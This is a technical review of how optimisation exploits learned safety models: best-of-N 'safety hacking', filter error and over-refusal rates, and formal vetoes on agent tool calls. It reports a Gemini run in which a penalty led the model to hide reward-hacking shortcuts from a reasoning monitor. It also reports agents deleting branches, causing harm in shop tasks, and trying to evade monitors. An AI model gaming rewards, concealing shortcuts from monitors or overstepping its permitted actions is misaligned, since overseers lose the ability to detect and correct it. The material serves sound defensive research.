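Training, like an attacker, can find responses that a safety model misjudges. When a developer trains a language model for reward while keeping a learned cost low, training favours responses that score well on both, and some of these do so only because the cost model is wrong about them. A cost model can therefore be accurate on the reference model's responses and much less accurate on the trained model's.

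### From average error to true harm

Let $h(x, y)$ be the true harm of a response and $c(x, y)$ its learned cost, on the same scale. For example, $h$ can be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, with $c$ the predicted probability of harm. Suppose the cost model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(h - c)^2\big]}$$

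The new policy's expected true harm has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[h - c]$$

The developer can measure the learned cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$, and HC-RLHF's certificate covers only that part. The remainder is the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm on the new policy's responses. To relate it to the reference model's responses, weight each of them by the probability ratio $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h - c] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,(h - c)]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. This gives

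$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w^2\big]$$

$K$ is 1 when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the added term is 0.1 at $K = 1$ and 1.0 at $K = 100$, where the bound is uninformative if harm cannot exceed 1.

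The bound can be exact. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the cost model scores that response as 0 and all others correctly. Then $\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. The table shows what happens if training makes the harmful response more common. The average learned cost is 0 in every row.

| Share of harmful responses | $K$ | Bound on true harm | Actual true harm |
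|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference model) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is loose in the first row and exact in the last, where the new policy gives only the response that the cost model gets wrong. A policy that moved the same distance towards responses with accurate scores would have the same $K$ and do no extra harm. The bound is also loose for a cost model that mostly overestimates harm, but the proof still works if $\varepsilon$ counts only underestimates.

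An error of 0.1 is optimistic for current safety models. A classifier that is confidently wrong about 8% of the reference model's responses has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.28, so the added term reaches 1 at $K = 12.5$.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

RLHF already penalises distance from the reference model, but it measures that distance with the KL divergence. Both quantities average the same ratio over the new policy's responses:

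$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln w], \qquad K = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$$

A response that has become a million times as likely counts as 14 in the first average and as a million in the second. Since the logarithm is concave, $K$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, but the KL divergence sets no upper bound on $K$.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million tries, and the new policy gives it once in a hundred. If the probabilities of all other responses shrink proportionally to compensate, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but $K$ is 101. If the reference model gave the response once in a trillion tries instead, the KL divergence would be 0.22 and $K$ would be 100 million.

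This matters most for rare, severe harm. Suppose the one-in-a-million response does 100 units of harm and the cost model scores it as 0. The error on the reference model's responses is again 0.1, and their average harm is 0.0001. The new policy's average harm is 1.0, ten thousand times as much.

If harm can't exceed 1, a small KL divergence limits the damage in another way. By Pinsker's inequality, the total probability that moves from some responses to others is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 20% for a divergence of 0.08. But this limit reaches 100% at a divergence of 2, and it doesn't protect against harms that are rare and very large.

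Even in a well-behaved case, $K$ grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$. If $r - \lambda c$ is normally distributed over the reference model's responses, then $K = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 2.3 gives a $K$ of about 100. Halving $\beta$ raises the divergence to 9.2 and $K$ to about 100 million.

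Long responses make this worse because the probability ratios of their tokens multiply, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. If each token multiplies $K$ by 1.05, a 100-token response has $K = 131$ and a 200-token response has $K$ above 17,000.

A developer can estimate $K$ by averaging $w$ over the new policy's responses, since the developer can compute the probability of any response under both language models. The estimate is unreliable because a few responses with very large $w$ can account for most of $K$, which is also why $K$ is dangerous. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the response with the very large $w$, and the estimate would then be about 1.

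Researchers first studied this problem in reward models. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a smaller model, the score from the large model rose and then fell. This became known as reward-model overoptimisation. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. They call $K$ the "coverage coefficient" and add a penalty on $K - 1$, the chi-squared divergence, to the KL penalty.

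A penalty on $K$ changes how much a high score can raise a response's probability. If scores span 10 points and $\beta = 1$, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. A chi-squared penalty alone, with weight $\beta/2$, allows a factor of at most 11. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their combined penalty, the trained policy competes with any policy that the reference model's data cover well and is never much worse than the reference model. Their theorem concerns a learned reward, so a developer who wanted the same protection for a learned cost would have to extend it.

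The KL penalty is still useful in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with training that rewards varied output but has no penalty for leaving the reference model. With a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, training without the penalty kept drifting from the reference model and ended in overoptimisation, even when PPO's clipping range, which limits the size of each step, was as small as 0.0001. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable.

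### Filtering, then choosing the highest reward

A developer can run into the same problem without any training. Suppose a system samples $N$ responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. If there are no ties, this selection has $K = N^2/(2N - 1)$, or about $N/2$, so choosing the best of 200 responses gives a $K$ of about 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that actual losses can grow with $N$. It constructs cases in which choosing the best of $N$ loses at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ of true reward compared with a good policy, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error.

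Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that also has a safety filter. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes $N$ independent responses to a prompt.
2. A learned safety model scores them, and the system discards every response with a safety score below a threshold $b$.
3. A reward model ranks the rest, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If no response has passed, it returns nothing.

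They call it "safety hacking" when the returned response passed the filter but is truly unsafe. How often this happens depends on contamination, the share of unsafe responses among those that pass, and amplification, the extra probability that selection by reward gives to the unsafe ones. If 1% of passed responses are unsafe and the system picks one at random, the user gets an unsafe response 1% of the time, whatever the value of $N$. Picking the response with the highest reward can raise or lower that figure.

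### When more samples make the system less safe

What matters is how unsafe and safe responses compare at the very top of the reward scale. Take any reward level $t$. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The system certainly returns an unsafe response if at least one unsafe sample passes with a reward above $t$ and no safe one does. So

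$$P(\text{unsafe}) \ge \big(1 - \Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

Suppose no safe response has a reward above $t$, and 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and have a reward above $t$. The chance of an unsafe answer is then at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues also give a condition under which the chance of an unsafe answer approaches 1 as $N$ grows. There must be a reward level, which may rise with $N$, such that the expected number of safe responses above it falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit:

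$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

Unsafe responses can be extremely rare and still meet this condition. In a two-response example from the paper, the unsafe response has probability $m$ and a slightly higher reward than the safe one, and the filter wrongly passes it. The errors of both models are proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so they approach zero as $m$ does. If $m$ is one in 10,000, the safety model's error is at most 0.01, but with about 30,000 samples the system returns the unsafe response 95% of the time. A better safety model therefore gives no lasting protection if the developer keeps increasing the number of samples.

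A simulation shows how this works with noisy rewards. Each sample has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of the returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

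By that point there are about 3,200 safe candidates and 82 unsafe ones. The highest safe reward is typically about 1.5, and the highest unsafe reward about 2.6, because the larger errors in the unsafe rewards more than offset the smaller number of unsafe candidates. When the researchers gave both groups the same standard deviation, 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples. Drawing more samples is dangerous only when the unsafe responses' rewards have the longer upper tail.

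### The test with language models

To see whether this happens with real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, ranked those that passed. The researchers then repeated the ranking with another reward model, Skywork, using the same responses and filter decisions. They also repeated the original test with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma.

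An unsafe response is returned either because no safe response passed the filter or because the safe responses that passed had lower rewards. The table gives the share of returned responses that were unsafe and splits the figure for 256 samples into these two cases. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Filter and reward model | One sample | 256 samples | No safe response passed | Safe response had lower reward |
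|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 samples, nearly every prompt had at least one safe response, so the ranking caused most of the unsafe answers. As the number of samples grew, the system became less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. Since both tests had the same contamination, the difference is entirely due to the reward models.

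The percentages exclude prompts for which the system returned nothing, and the share of such prompts also depends on $N$. With ShieldGemma, this share fell from 14% at one sample to 1% at 256. Returning nothing is a safe outcome for a harmful request, and sampling more gives the filter more chances to make a mistake, so the unsafe share of all prompts rose by more than the table suggests, from roughly 10% to 15%.

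The effect in these tests is real but modest, far below the near-certainty in the simulation. All the prompts were harmful requests. If 1% of a chatbot's users make such requests, the increase with Llama Guard and Beaver would affect about one user in 2,300.

A third model, the HarmBench classifier, judged whether the responses were harmful, and no one checked its judgements. Wachi and colleagues say that they do not treat them as ground truth. The test therefore measures how often a response selected by a reward model passes Llama Guard but fails the HarmBench classifier. If the HarmBench classifier tends to mistake detailed but harmless answers for harmful ones, a reward model that gives detailed answers higher scores would raise the measured rate without making the responses more harmful. If the two classifiers miss the same kinds of harm, the true rate is higher than the table shows.

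### What limiting the concentration can repair

Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to stop the system from concentrating too heavily on the highest rewards. The system still filters the responses, but then picks one at random, with weights

$$w_i = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{r_i - \theta}{\beta}\Big)$$

Rewards outside a fixed range of width $R$ move to its nearest end, and the system chooses $\theta$ so that the weights average 1. No weight can then exceed $1 + R/\beta$. This caps $K$, measured relative to the responses that pass the filter, at the same value. If $\kappa$ is the unsafe share of those responses, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

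$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1 - \kappa)}$$

for any number of samples. In the simulation, $\kappa$ was 2.5% and $R$ was 4, so with $\beta = 1$ the bound is 34%. The observed rate was much better, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every $N$. Weaker regularisation let some of the amplification back in. With 8,192 samples, the unsafe share was 4% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 15% at $\beta = 0.02$.

This method can't remove unsafe responses that have passed the filter, because it has no information about which ones they are. If 9% of the passed responses are unsafe, even a uniformly random choice returns one 9% of the time. A better filter helps, but the bound falls only with the square root of the contamination. Cutting $\kappa$ from 2.5% to 0.1% reduces the bound from 34% to 6.4%.

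The method can also be less safe than choosing the response with the highest reward. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when choosing by highest reward. Skywork tended to rank safe responses at the top, so limiting the concentration lost some of that benefit. A developer who had tested only up to 256 samples could not be sure that the benefit would last, since a larger sample might include a rare unsafe response with a very high reward.

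The proofs require independent samples that each go through the filter once. Systems that revise a draft until it passes, or search step by step for a high-scoring plan, do not meet this condition. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such systems may amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

### Do the reward and safety models fail independently?

When two separate models make correlated errors, each catches fewer of the other's mistakes. Suppose each model misses 6% of harmful responses. Both miss 0.36% if their errors are independent, but 3.2%, nearly nine times as many, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

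The reward and cost models are likely to make correlated errors. Chittepu and colleagues trained HC-RLHF's reward and cost models on one dataset with two sets of labels, as in Safe RLHF, so neither model has data on kinds of response missing from that dataset. The labels can also share errors. A labeller without training in chemistry may fail to notice that an answer describes a dangerous synthesis, mark it as safe, and rank it as more helpful because it is so detailed. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately doesn't prevent this, because both errors come from the labeller's lack of knowledge.

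The two learned scores were only weakly correlated in the tests of LARA, but their errors could still be correlated. For example, both models could be wrong about the same 1% of responses. To measure correlated errors, a developer would need trusted labels for responses that both models had scored.

For selection by reward, though, independent errors would not be enough. Beaver learned from rankings of helpfulness alone, and detailed instructions for a crime are more helpful than a refusal to the person who asked for them. If the filter wrongly passes such instructions, even a perfectly accurate helpfulness model will choose them, so an error in the filter alone can cause the failure.

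This is probably part of why Beaver and Skywork gave opposite results, if Skywork's training data included preferences for refusing harmful requests. Llama Guard and Beaver come from different developers, so the failure doesn't depend on shared labellers. Wachi and colleagues did not compare models with shared and separate training data, so their results don't show how much shared data would add.

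Separating safety from the reward makes labels more consistent, but a reward model that has learned nothing about harm can't penalise unsafe responses that the filter passes by mistake. Including some safety judgements in the reward as well as in the filter would give up part of the separation but might rank those responses lower. A developer can check for the problem before release by having people label a sample of passed responses as safe or unsafe and comparing the highest rewards in the two groups.

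### Driving tasks with a known cost

In language-model experiments, another model usually judges harm. A driving simulator counts collisions directly, so researchers can check whether a learned safety signal improves true safety. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added such a signal to PPO-Lagrangian. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. CLIP compared images of the road with descriptions of good states and of bad ones, such as a car about to hit a barrier.

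The score for good states, scaled by a measure of confidence, became a small bonus in the reward. The update of $\lambda$ used both the score for bad states and the simulator's true cost. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100.

| Task | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
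|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Driving, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Driving, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Reaching a goal by car | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The same signal reduced catastrophes on the hard roads and more than doubled them on the easy ones. The result on the easy roads comes from only three runs per method, and catastrophe rates differed by 7 to 8 points when the researchers repeated the training with the same settings. Part of the improvement on the hard roads may also come from cars that barely drove. With CLIP, 29% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% without it.

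The signal did not work as its designers intended. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming checked CLIP's scores over the 40 steps before each collision and found no sign that they predicted it. The CLIP term also had a negligible effect on $\lambda$. One likely reason is that CLIP's score lies between 0 and 1, while an episode's excess cost can run to dozens. Averaging the scores over many episodes also discards their timing, so even a score that rose just before each crash would have added little information to the update.

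This experiment shows that a sensible-looking learned signal can make a system less safe even when the true cost is part of training. It does not test how well a policy can exploit a learned cost, because the simulator's true cost still set the limit. The researchers could detect the harm on the easy roads only because the simulator counted it. A chatbot developer who had only learned scores might miss similar harm.

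### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem at Google, where a Gemini training run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Models often mention plans to do this in their reasoning before carrying them out, which lets a monitor catch them.

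Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

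Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 did not. By the end there were 126, of which 80 appeared in the reasoning and 46 did not. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a 10% fall in shortcuts while the true number rose by a quarter. (The 61% fall is larger because it counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer or different words.)

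The penalty reduced how often the model mentioned shortcuts, which was what it measured. In terms of the bound, the monitor made few errors on the original model's behaviour, but training moved the model towards behaviour that the monitor missed. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although both runs were small and neither was part of a released model.

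Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, the developer gives up a direct way to discourage bad plans, but the monitor's errors stay closer to those the developer measured because training does not directly push the model to avoid detection.

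## Vetoes on language-model outputs and agent actions

A veto stops a harmful output or action before it takes effect, whatever the model learned in training. The shields that researchers built for robots and games come with a safety proof, which depends on four conditions:

- The safety rule refers only to things the shield can observe.
- The shield's model of consequences covers everything that can happen.
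- A safe action is always available.
- Every action has to go through the shield.

The shield for the car near the cliff meets all four conditions as long as the brakes work. It has the exact distance and speed, it can calculate where each action leads, it can always brake, and the car can't move without it. Developers of language models use two kinds of veto: a learned filter that scores text, and a formal rule that a program checks before an agent's tool call runs.

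### How a learned filter decides

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" given a list of forbidden categories. A system can block the text if the probability Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" passes a threshold. Other filters use the internal activations of the model they guard. The one in *Safe responses matter* (2026) has a small classifier for each of several layers, compares each classifier's output with a threshold, and takes a majority vote. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's deployed filter, which scores each response together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

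A filter of this kind sits where a shield does, because every response must pass it before reaching the user. But it can't observe harm directly, as a simulator registers a collision, and it has no model of consequences. It blocks text that resembles what people have labelled harmful. Developers can therefore measure its error rates on past samples, but they can't prove that it will judge the next response correctly.

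### False acceptances and over-refusal

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several filters on the same test items. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's error rates to 10,000 hypothetical responses, of which 100 are harmful.

| Filter | Harmful items passed | Harmless items blocked | Harmful responses passed, of 100 | Harmless responses blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 35 | 475 |
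| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 11 | 1,297 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 50 | 376 |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 17 | 1,851 |
| General-purpose models (average) | 18.2% | 32.9% | 18 | 3,257 |

Even the filters with the fewest false alarms would block several times as many harmless responses as harmful ones, because harmful responses are rare.

These averages combine results that vary widely by kind of harm. In *BELLS-O* (2026), which used 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories, Llama Guard 4 detected between 42% and 87% of the exchanges, depending on the category. Results also change with the test set. ShieldGemma 9B passed half of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* and rarely blocked harmless ones, but in *TRACE* (2026) the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they passed unsafe content. A developer therefore can't assume that an error rate from one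 dataset will hold for another set of users.

Test sets often include harmless prompts that look harmful, so they can overstate over-refusal in ordinary use. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 6.1% to 15.4% of prompts in two such tests, but only 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless text queries. Anthropic reports much lower refusal rates for its own products. Its first generation of classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The successor refuses 0.05% of production traffic. These classifiers mainly target help with weapons, a much narrower task than general moderation. Refusal rates also don't measure how often classifiers let harmful content through.

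A high detection rate can be just as misleading. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), one small model scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 for avoiding over-sensitivity, because it classified a large share of harmless queries as harmful.

### Is refusal always safe?

A stock refusal contains no dangerous instructions, so a chatbot always has a safe action available if the rule covers only what it writes. It may not always have one if the designers also care about what happens to a user who gets no answer.

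*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used medical questions to test filters that block a question before the language model can answer it. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B both stopped more than 98% of harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions (64 in total), while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Blocking a harmless question about overdose symptoms could delay treatment.

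A veto can also replace a good response with a worse one. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B usually refused harmful medical questions in a way that addressed the user's situation, scoring 96.2% on the benchmark's measure of this. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3% because the filter's stock refusal replaced the model's own.

### A learned veto on actions

Learned filters can also check an agent's actions. Anthropic built "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, after agents had deleted remote branches of a code repository because they misread an instruction, or tried to change a production database. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call so that the user does not have to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode is now standard on the company's individual and team plans.

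The classifier works in two stages, and gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for both. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by mistake. Adding the second cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage examines only calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove flags, including correct ones, but can't add any. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so a 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

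If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block in 100 harmless calls. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineering team that found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. Some of those denials were presumably correct.

### From a temporal rule to a blocked call

Tool calls have names, arguments and an order, so a program can check some rules about them exactly. Take the rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before reading that customer's record. In temporal logic, it is

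$$\neg\,\text{read}(c)\;\; W\;\; \text{auth}(c) \qquad \text{for every customer } c$$

The operator $W$, "weak until", means that the agent may not read $c$'s record until it has authenticated $c$, and may never read it if it never does so. The automaton for this rule has two working states for each customer:

| State | Authentication succeeds | Agent tries to read the record |
|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | Move to "authenticated" | Block |
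| Authenticated | No change | Permit |

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply a rule like this to a simulated shop. Their system, Agent-C, checks each call as the language model generates it:

1. A customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a camera and gives her order number. The language model proposes a call that fetches the order's details.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far, which is empty. It passes the list and the rule to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. They can't, because the rule requires an earlier authentication.
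3. Agent-C discards the call before it runs, and the language model generates another.
4. The model now proposes looking up the customer by email address. The rules permit this, and the tool returns a customer ID.
5. The model proposes fetching the order again. Agent-C looks up the order's owner, and the call runs only if the owner's ID matches the one from step 4.

The check in step 5 prevents an authenticated customer from reading other people's orders. When Kamath and colleagues gave the same case to an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges compliance with written policies, the agent immediately fetched the order and disclosed its details.

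They prove that if the calls so far satisfy the rules and Agent-C returns another call, the longer list satisfies them too. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data the rules refer to. A call runs only if Z3 finds the formulas consistent, so a timeout blocks it. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C returns an error message, which doesn't change the shop's data.

### Rules about what must happen later

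For the authentication rule, checking one call at a time is enough, because the agent can always decline to read the record. Other rules require looking further ahead. Suppose an agent may lock an account during a fraud check but must unlock it before the session ends, and unlocking requires a supervisor's approval. Agent-C permits a call if some continuation would satisfy the rules, so it permits the lock because the supervisor might approve. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can't finish without breaking a rule, even by doing nothing further, and the session ends in an error with the account still locked.

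A safety game avoids this trap by letting the environment choose the supervisor's answer, which rules out the lock. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a game from a company's manual. Besides blocking unsafe calls, it marks calls that make progress towards finishing the task and suggests one of them when it blocks a call.

A veto can stop an agent from acting but can't force it to act. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore treats a duty, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, as pending until the agent fulfils it. At the end of the session, the paper's system, ContrAgent, reminds the agent of any pending duty and records a failure if the agent still doesn't comply.

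ContrAgent's rules also separate what the agent must do from what its environment must supply. If the environment fails to supply it, ContrAgent blocks the event, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' original shield permits everything once its assumptions fail. But blocking a tool's result only hides it from the agent and doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

### Actions that bypass the named tools

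An agent that can run shell commands can bypass a rule about the tool that fetches orders, because a short script could read the same data directly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks what a command does instead of its name. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It then translates these records into actions such as "copy" or "upload". The changes become permanent only if the policy permits every action.

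Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. In one example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site, but not the company's server inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report takes on the inventory's "sensitive" label. Tether then blocks the same upload command that it permitted earlier.

Sistla and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover action sequences of any length, but not the translation from system records to actions. The researchers tested that translation with random programs and with an agent that tried to get around it.

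They replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks and compared Tether with auto mode:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, and because the researchers refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs. Even so, auto mode with the same policy blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether. Tether caught more attacks, including those inside scripts, which auto mode missed because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do.

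If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of the runs that Tether blocked would be attacks, even with perfect detection.

### Tasks lost to blocking

A veto that stops every violation may also stop most useful work. Xiao and colleagues measured both effects on simulated customer-service tasks in seven domains. They defined success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks the system correctly blocked.

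| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent and the language-model judge were equally safe, but the judge blocked so much that agents completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, putting the policy in the prompt gave a safety rate of 45%. ContrAgent's rate stayed at 98% because its checks don't depend on the agent's abilities. These tasks suit formal rules unusually well, since the benchmark already supplies each policy as a structured set of conditions.

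Blocking can increase the number of completed tasks if the agent can try again. In Kamath and colleagues' shop, Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents had previously completed by breaking a rule, which didn't count. In 17 further shop tasks where a user pursued a forbidden goal, Claude caused the harm 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

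Anand and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's share from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. With other guards, agents often repeated a blocked call until they failed. On one set of tasks, DynaGuard reduced the success rate of the open model Gemma 4 from 51% to 28%. MENTOR's advice helps agents avoid this repetition, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed most of the retail tasks at least once in five attempts.

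### Why the same logic can be precise or crude

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules that were not tailored to each task. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. On recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking tasks, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks alone, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

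The logic worked correctly, but none of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule that permits transfers only after approval flags every transfer. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. In another benchmark, τ-bench, agents talk to a simulated user, and in 52.5% of runs the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. An approval rule can distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones only if the system lets someone approve actions.

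More specific rules were more precise. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about transfers with one that flags only payments to someone not in the account's earlier records, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, and detection fell from 79% to 70%.

ContrAgent did far better on AgentDojo. It stopped about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, although these figures pool 22 models. The main difference is that Xiao and colleagues took each task's legitimate recipients and targets from the benchmark's own solutions. Tether's designers likewise set the permitted files and hosts for each task from its description. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms by specifying in advance what each task requires, but a real user's request doesn't come with a list of legitimate recipients.

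### Translating a policy into logic

A proof about a rule is useful only if the rule means what the policy's authors intended. The shop's policy permits a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues translate this as

$$\text{same payment method} \;\;\lor\;\; \text{payment ID contains "gift\_card"}$$

They call the translation faithful, but the second condition doesn't require the gift card to belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, Agent-C would permit a refund to someone else's gift card, and its proof would still be valid. Their example of the authentication rule is too strict. The policy accepts either an email address or a name and postcode, but the formula includes only the email lookup. Used alone, it would block customers who identify themselves by name and postcode.

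Language models can do the translation, with similar risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules for the shop from the English policy, and a small agent performed exactly as well with them as with the handwritten rules. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual, another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models doesn't prove the rules capture every requirement, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models. If all the models misread an ambiguous sentence the same way, the process won't detect the error.

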